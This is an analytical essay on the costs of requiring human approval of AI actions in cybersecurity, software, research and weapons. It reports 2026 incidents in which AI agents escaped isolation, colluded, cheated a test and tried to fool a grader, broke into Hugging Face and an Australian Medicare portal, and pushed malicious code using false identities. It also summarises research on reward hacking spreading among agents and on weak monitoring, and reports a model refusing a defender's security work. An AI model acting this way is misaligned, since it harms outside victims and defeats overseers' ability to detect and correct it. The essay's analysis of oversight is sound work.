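The AI company Anthropic shows in unusual detail where repairs are delayed. Since April 2026, its Project Glasswing has used AI models to search for flaws in important software. For open-source programs, which anyone may inspect and reuse, Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check the models' findings before it tells the maintainers who look after the code. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on its disclosure dashboard.

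| Stage | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without the check | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step". The firms had checked only 17% of the candidates and rejected few of those, confirming 94%. The later stages were slow too. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws, because it and the firms lacked the capacity, and maintainers had patched only 12% of those it had reported. Without the check, Anthropic could have sent maintainers 37,966 reports instead of 5,087. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

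VulnCheck's view of the project is harsher. It counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. The ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's figure of 629 comes from a different record, and Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202. KIberblick argues in *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find and quietly repair in their own products. Anthropic's count has also risen since May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according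 to a dashboard extract published by Openwall (2026).

Companies that own the code they are repairing have moved faster. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than that number in its own internal systems. Engineers at these companies presumably approve changes too, but the companies can hire more engineers and set their priorities, which an open-source project with two volunteers cannot do. This suggests that most of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled people and very little from the requirement to get their approval. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that in a July 2026 survey of more than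 80 American security leaders, 37% said the biggest obstacle to securing the software they rely on was finding more flaws than they could repair.

### What happened when Anthropic removed the check

In October 2026 Anthropic began offering maintainers the AI's findings without human review because, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The voluntary service, OSS Scanner, is close to an experiment in dropping human approval from one stage of security work. Anthropic intends it for projects that already keep up with their serious reports.

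Early results conflict on how many of the findings are valid. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version, across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates and one was invalid. But VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they received as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. The other nine were awaiting assessment.

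A maintainer reads about 1.1 reports for each useful one according to the testers' figures, but more than four according to curl's. Curl is a single, heavily scrutinised program, so its figure may well be unusual. Maintainers are also better placed than outside testers to judge whether a bug endangers their users. They disagree with the AI about severity as well, which matters because defenders who can repair only a few flaws a week need accurate ratings. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws both had rated, Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

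So a human check can speed up the defence as a whole, making the competitive penalty negative, if it saves work for someone whose time is even scarcer than the checker's. The check itself can also be made faster. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that when a report includes a working attack, an engineer "can verify it right away". An AI system that supplies this kind of proof makes the decision much quicker and leaves the person in charge.

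### Attacks that take seconds

Defenders install patches to prepare for an attack, but once an attacker is inside a network, they have to cut off the affected computers, and they have much less time to do it. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud (2026), which drew on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations.

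An analyst who needs 15 minutes to read an alert, check it and approve the isolation of a computer would have acted in time in 2022. In 2025, the second group would already have been inside for more than 14 minutes. That group still has to find something worth stealing, so the whole attack takes longer than 22 seconds. Google Cloud attributes the change to groups working together directly instead of selling access on underground markets, so AI isn't necessarily the cause. But no human reviewer can reliably act within 22 seconds, however well staffed the team is, so this delay is the result of requiring approval.

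Whether to remove the human-approval requirement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly disconnecting a computer costs a company $10,000, letting an attack spread costs $1 million, and waiting for a person always lets it spread, then automatic disconnection is cheaper whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. In a hospital, a wrong disconnection might kill a patient, so the threshold would be much higher. A supervision rule avoids most of the problem, because the system disconnects the computer at once and a person can reconnect it a few minutes later.

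### Software written with AI

Defenders also compete with attackers on how quickly they can build. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and adjusted for the trend among colleagues whose use had not changed.

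Output per developer roughly doubled over ten months. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI in their main estimate, though some of their other methods gave much smaller figures. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

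These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a mandate would have reduced the number of changes the company could accept. If the law had required a person to review every change, and the reviewers could not have handled more than they did, the company could have accepted only 68% as many, which is still twice its early-2025 volume. A rule that required careful review would have reduced the number far more, because by the end reviewers were commenting on only 21% of the changes and approving most of the others without comment.

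The missing reviews had no obvious ill effects. The share of changes that engineers later reversed, if anything, fell slightly. This is weak evidence that human reviewers were catching few serious mistakes, or that AI reviewers caught them just as well. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a short-term measure that misses many defects. An attacker might find a security flaw years after everyone has stopped looking at the code, so the study can't show that unreviewed software is as safe as reviewed software.

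Human review also slowed the changes it covered. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers. He and colleagues found no extra rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

Open-source projects show how people behave when no one requires review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related code repositories. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI and a somewhat smaller share of the rest, but under 30% of those from contributors who run fleets of AI agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, people reviewed about 50% of the same contributors' changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most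 changes people made together with AI went through without explicit review. A mandate would add real work for such projects because they have largely stopped doing these reviews.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Most of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it. Human approval may account for some of that loss, as may testing and deciding what to build. A defender benefits only from software that people install, so faster coding gives an outlaw who skips approval a smaller advantage than one might infer from the 180% figure.

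### AI research

Delays in AI research compound, but for now researchers appear to contribute enough to outweigh the delays they cause. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). No law required this human involvement. A mandate for a person to take part in every change would therefore have directly affected only about 12% of them, though a rule requiring formal approval could have slowed the others too.

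Two evaluations suggest why people are still involved. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single technique, but a laboratory that removed its researchers today would probably fall behind one that kept them.

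That could change quickly. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People are still part of that process, so his remark is consistent with the 88%. But if the figure fell to 20%, a mandate to include a person in every change would affect most of the work instead of a small part.

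Other sciences are limited by the pace of laboratory experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI heavily, but that it helps them much less with those experiments. Requiring a scientist to approve each experiment adds little delay to a project that spends months growing cells.

### Weapons

Armed forces publish very little about how long their crews take to decide to fire, or what they lose while deciding, but missile flight times show when a few seconds matter. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the crew has about 92 seconds before impact. A person who takes ten seconds to approve the defensive shot uses 11% of that time. Against a missile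 flying at 1,000 metres a second, the crew has 28 seconds, and the same ten seconds use 36% of it.

The number of incoming weapons is a bigger problem for defenders than their speed. If 50 drones approach and an officer spends five seconds on each, the last approval comes after more than four minutes. An officer who gives a single approval to fire on everything approaching from that direction needs only five seconds. Both officers satisfy a rule that a person must decide to fire, unless the rule requires a separate decision for each target. By contrast, when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, even an hour's review has almost no disadvantage and may save the people inside.

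Human approval does not help much if the person has no time to check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. With more time, the crew might have held fire, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

### Where a delay would matter

The table compares activities by how much time human approval adds and how much the wait would help an opponent. The entries for isolating computers and for weapons use the illustrative times above.

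| Activity | Delay from human approval | Main cause of the total delay | Value of the delay to an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating computers during an attack | Minutes | Approval | High |
| Shooting down missiles and drones | Seconds, or minutes if each target needs approval | Approval | Very high |
| Installing urgent patches | Hours or days | Workload and testing | High for a few hundred flaws a year |
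| Installing routine patches | Hours or days | Workload and testing | Low |
| Checking AI-found flaws before reporting them | Weeks or months | Too few reviewers | Uncertain, since skipping the check can waste maintainers' time |
| Accepting ordinary software changes | Up to a third of output if a person must review them all | Reviewers' workload | Low at first, more if it persists |
| AI research | Probably negative overall in late 2026 | Research itself | High once AI needs little help |
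| Planned military strikes | Minutes or hours | Planning | Low |
| Dismissing workers or refusing insurance claims | Days | Approval | Almost none |

A mandate is most dangerous where approval causes most of the delay and the opponent can exploit that delay. On this evidence, that happens mainly in emergencies, but the evidence is much weaker for emergencies than for software because nobody seems to have compared defence with and without human approval under otherwise equal conditions.

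A security company that protects thousands of networks could run that comparison. Its AI system would isolate suspicious computers immediately on a randomly chosen half of the networks, where an analyst could reverse the decision, and wait for an analyst's approval on the other half. Hired testers would then attack both halves in the same way, with the owners' permission, and the company would record how far each attack spread and how many uncompromised computers the AI system disconnected. If 10% of attacks spread when the system waited and 5% spread when it acted immediately, about 435 test attacks on each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

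Measuring the delay in patching would be easier still, because an organisation would only have to record when each patch arrived, when testing finished, when the request reached an approver and when the approver signed. An exemption from approval would be worth having for urgent patches if they regularly waited two days for a manager to approve them. If signatures took only two hours of the 43 days, an exemption would achieve almost nothing and the money would be better spent on engineers.

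## How rules and human checks fared against AI systems in 2026

Waiting for human approval is worthwhile only if the people checking catch problems. In 2026, AI systems belonging to law-abiding organisations broke into other people's computers or tried to. Reports on three of these incidents describe which checks caught them.

The incidents also test how far rules can constrain misaligned AI through the organisation that runs it. None of the human-involvement mandates described earlier covers an AI agent in a laboratory test. The relevant rules were the testers' instructions, the developers' security procedures, and other organisations' limits on access to their computers.

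### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on isolation instead, so the agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Their instructions allowed them to attack only an assigned target, using one specified flaw.

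Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents got round the isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

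The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had been given tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, there were 198 such tasks out of 898, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among them. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject answers produced this way. They spent days trying to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

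OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted their answers immediately and received full marks. The prospect of a check deterred many of them from this simple cheat, but they still tried to cheat. Their attempts to defeat the check did much more damage than the simple cheat would have.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the shared discussion at the time took part. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that at least one agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

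### The alarm that did not stop the test

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm during an earlier run of ExploitGym. Responders traced the activity to the agents, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down, closed the gaps they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

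On 27 June, OpenAI had an alarm, a largely correct diagnosis and people who could have recommended stopping the run. A mandate that only required someone to be able to halt the system, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk uses, would have changed nothing. A rule requiring a test to stop until someone explained the alarm would have been more useful. It might still not have prevented the July attack, which came from a later run, but it would have given staff more time to notice that the agents were working together. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood how significant this was.

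In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access in several parts. Most of them stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, and nothing suggests that anyone had noticed the attack and stopped the agents. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

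OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in only on 20 July, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An alarm on 19 July had alerted the company to agents attacking its research computers, and the investigation led to Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face the same day and went public the day after. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model.

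Even afterwards, people could not read everything the agents had written. The agents sent about 63,000 messages besides the files they shared, and reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 175 hours. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of words long. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Readers on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had restricted the inquiry to a few days in July and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

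### Eighty-three days to an email

Unlike the agents in ExploitGym, which were supposed to attack software, the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June had only been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government released to parliament. On 19 June the agent tried to get unpublished data from one health agency and failed. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

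OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent the message to an email address for public tip-offs, and the agency's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the problem might extend to three other government systems.

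OpenAI later apologised. It said the breach happened during training and involved an internal model without the safeguards it applies to public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should also have responded better.

Nobody is known to have noticed or stopped the agent at the time. A rule requiring a person to approve every website an agent visits in training would be unworkable if there are billions of runs to supervise. People could instead approve a short list of sites in advance and have software block the rest, which would satisfy a sensibly worded mandate. A deadline for reporting breaches would also have helped, but only partly. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within three days of 12 August, the agency would have known 26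 days earlier, but still 57 days after the breach.

### A change that a person refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that usually block dangerous activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

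Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed adding malicious code to a real open-source program. It used false identities to press the program's maintainer to accept the change and tried to hide what it had done when people became suspicious. The maintainer refused. Another person, who was suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm.

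This is the best example from 2026 of a human checkpoint stopping a misbehaving AI system whose operator did not yet know what it was doing. The agent was not trying to follow the maintainer's rules, but it could not get its code into the program without the maintainer's approval. No law required that approval, and many open-source projects have largely stopped reviewing changes from AI agents. If the agent had submitted its code to one of those projects, there might have been nobody to reject it.

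We can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers would catch such an attempt. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The earlier experiments on approval prompts also give us reason to doubt that every maintainer would do as well.

The misbehaviour began on 25 July, but AISI itself did not notice until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff looked at the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and is now building one.

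### What the rules reached

| Incident | Time until the operator knew | Who or what stopped the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days after the break-in | Hugging Face shut out the last agents, though most had already stopped |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Nobody, as far as is known |
| AISI's test | About 3 days | The maintainer refused the change, then AISI ended the runs |

All these systems belonged to organisations that could be sued or embarrassed and wanted to stop the misbehaviour once they learned of it. Australia's government is using the Medicare case to argue for AI safety legislation in 2027. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. So rules can reach misaligned AI while a law-abiding organisation runs it. But they work only as fast as the organisation notices what its systems are doing, and two of these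 three operators took more than a week.

Requiring an action to pass a check before it took effect worked much better than relying on somebody to notice it afterwards. Only the maintainer could block an action in advance. A mandate modelled on that case would require a person's approval at a few points where a system affects outsiders, such as publishing code or using a password it has found, but not for the thousands of steps in between.

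Instructions to AI systems also seem to matter. After the July attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its public products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into computers outside the test could fall more than 100-fold. A second AI system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI tested. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards after an embarrassing failure, so outside replication would be valuable. If the result holds, these agents were misaligned but still responded strongly to what people told them, which is encouraging for proposals to build law-following AI. However, even a hundredth of the original rate could mean many break-ins across billions of runs.

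AISI's agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, because AISI had not previously thought it necessary. Some of their tasks also appeared impossible when they were not, which may have pushed the agents towards extreme methods. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI has not established whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

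### How cheating spreads among agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly joined in after reading what other agents were doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

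When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The instructions and the model were the same in both cases.

Rejecting a cheat made other agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. That rate is far below 94% but far above 7%. In another experiment, the record first showed a cheat as accepted and then added that an audit had reversed the decision. This cut copying from 96% to 68%.

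Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When agents working alone simply read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid also considers the explanation that agents learn how to cheat from the shared record, which would explain why so many copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. If permission is the cause, supervisors should above all avoid mistaken approvals. They should also remove rejected work from the record if agents are learning from it.

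A single mistaken approval can undo the benefit of many correct refusals. Suppose twenty agents each submit one cheat to a human reviewer who catches 95% of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 64%, and every agent that sees it may then copy it. A mandate that counts how many decisions a person has reviewed would not account for this risk.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

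The results varied greatly by model and task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI model. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem they received. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the 94% figure does not measure how often agents break laws. The experiments do show that a model that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents, which a regulator would miss by testing one agent at a time.

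### Safe because they are weak?

The Hugging Face and AISI incidents happened in tests with safeguards switched off, and the Medicare breach happened in training. Ordinary customers don't use the models in those conditions. But people outside the companies know mostly about the cases that the companies chose to disclose or that a victim discovered. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recorded dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and it wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's findings.

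No AI system is publicly known to have kept itself running at scale beyond anyone's control. In all three incidents, the operator could end the agents' runs as soon as it knew about them. Some of the code that agents planted ran on Hugging Face's servers, but it carried out orders from agents still running at OpenAI. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether human checkpoints could contain a system that had copied itself onto stolen servers, the case that most worries opponents of mandates.

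It is unclear how long that will remain hypothetical. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, described in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

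Safety that depends on a model's limited ability lasts only until a much more capable model arrives. This is a reason to have people check limited models now, while they can still catch them. It is also a reason not to rely on those checks for long, because a more capable agent might write malicious code that no maintainer would recognise.

Today's agents are also fairly easy to catch because they seldom try to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July attack falsified their records to fool the automated grader, and some of their reasoning about it was very explicit. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That may be too pessimistic, since companies have disclosed several more incidents since July. But a model that hid its aims from its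 developers would produce fewer incidents to disclose, so a year with few disclosures would not necessarily be good news.

### When the outlaw is a person

Criminals and spies have used AI for attacks too, and the best-documented cases come from the companies whose models they used. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few.

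Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the spying campaign, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. No law required the spies to involve people, but they presumably found it useful, partly because Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up results. A defender that also needs a person for only a handful of decisions would be at little disadvantage against such a group. The disadvantage would grow if outlaws came to trust their systems with those decisions too, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

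OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately use the methods of its own runaway agents in the near future, but the company has an interest in presenting its failure as part of a wider problem. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 contain no sign that this had happened by then. However, they predate the July attack, and because they count flaws, they could miss a rise in the number of victims per flaw.

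The two kinds of case differ most in what happens after discovery. OpenAI and AISI wanted their agents to stop and told the people affected, whereas a spy agency wants its agents to continue, so somebody else has to stop them. In 2025, Anthropic was able to close the spies' accounts as it found them because they were using its service. It could not have enforced any rule of its own against them if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

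Restrictions on hosted models can also hold back defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight off the July attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. Its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The safety rules restricted what the models would do rather than requiring human approval, but they put a law-abiding defender at a disadvantage during an attack. Anthropic could reduce the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the restrictions for them.
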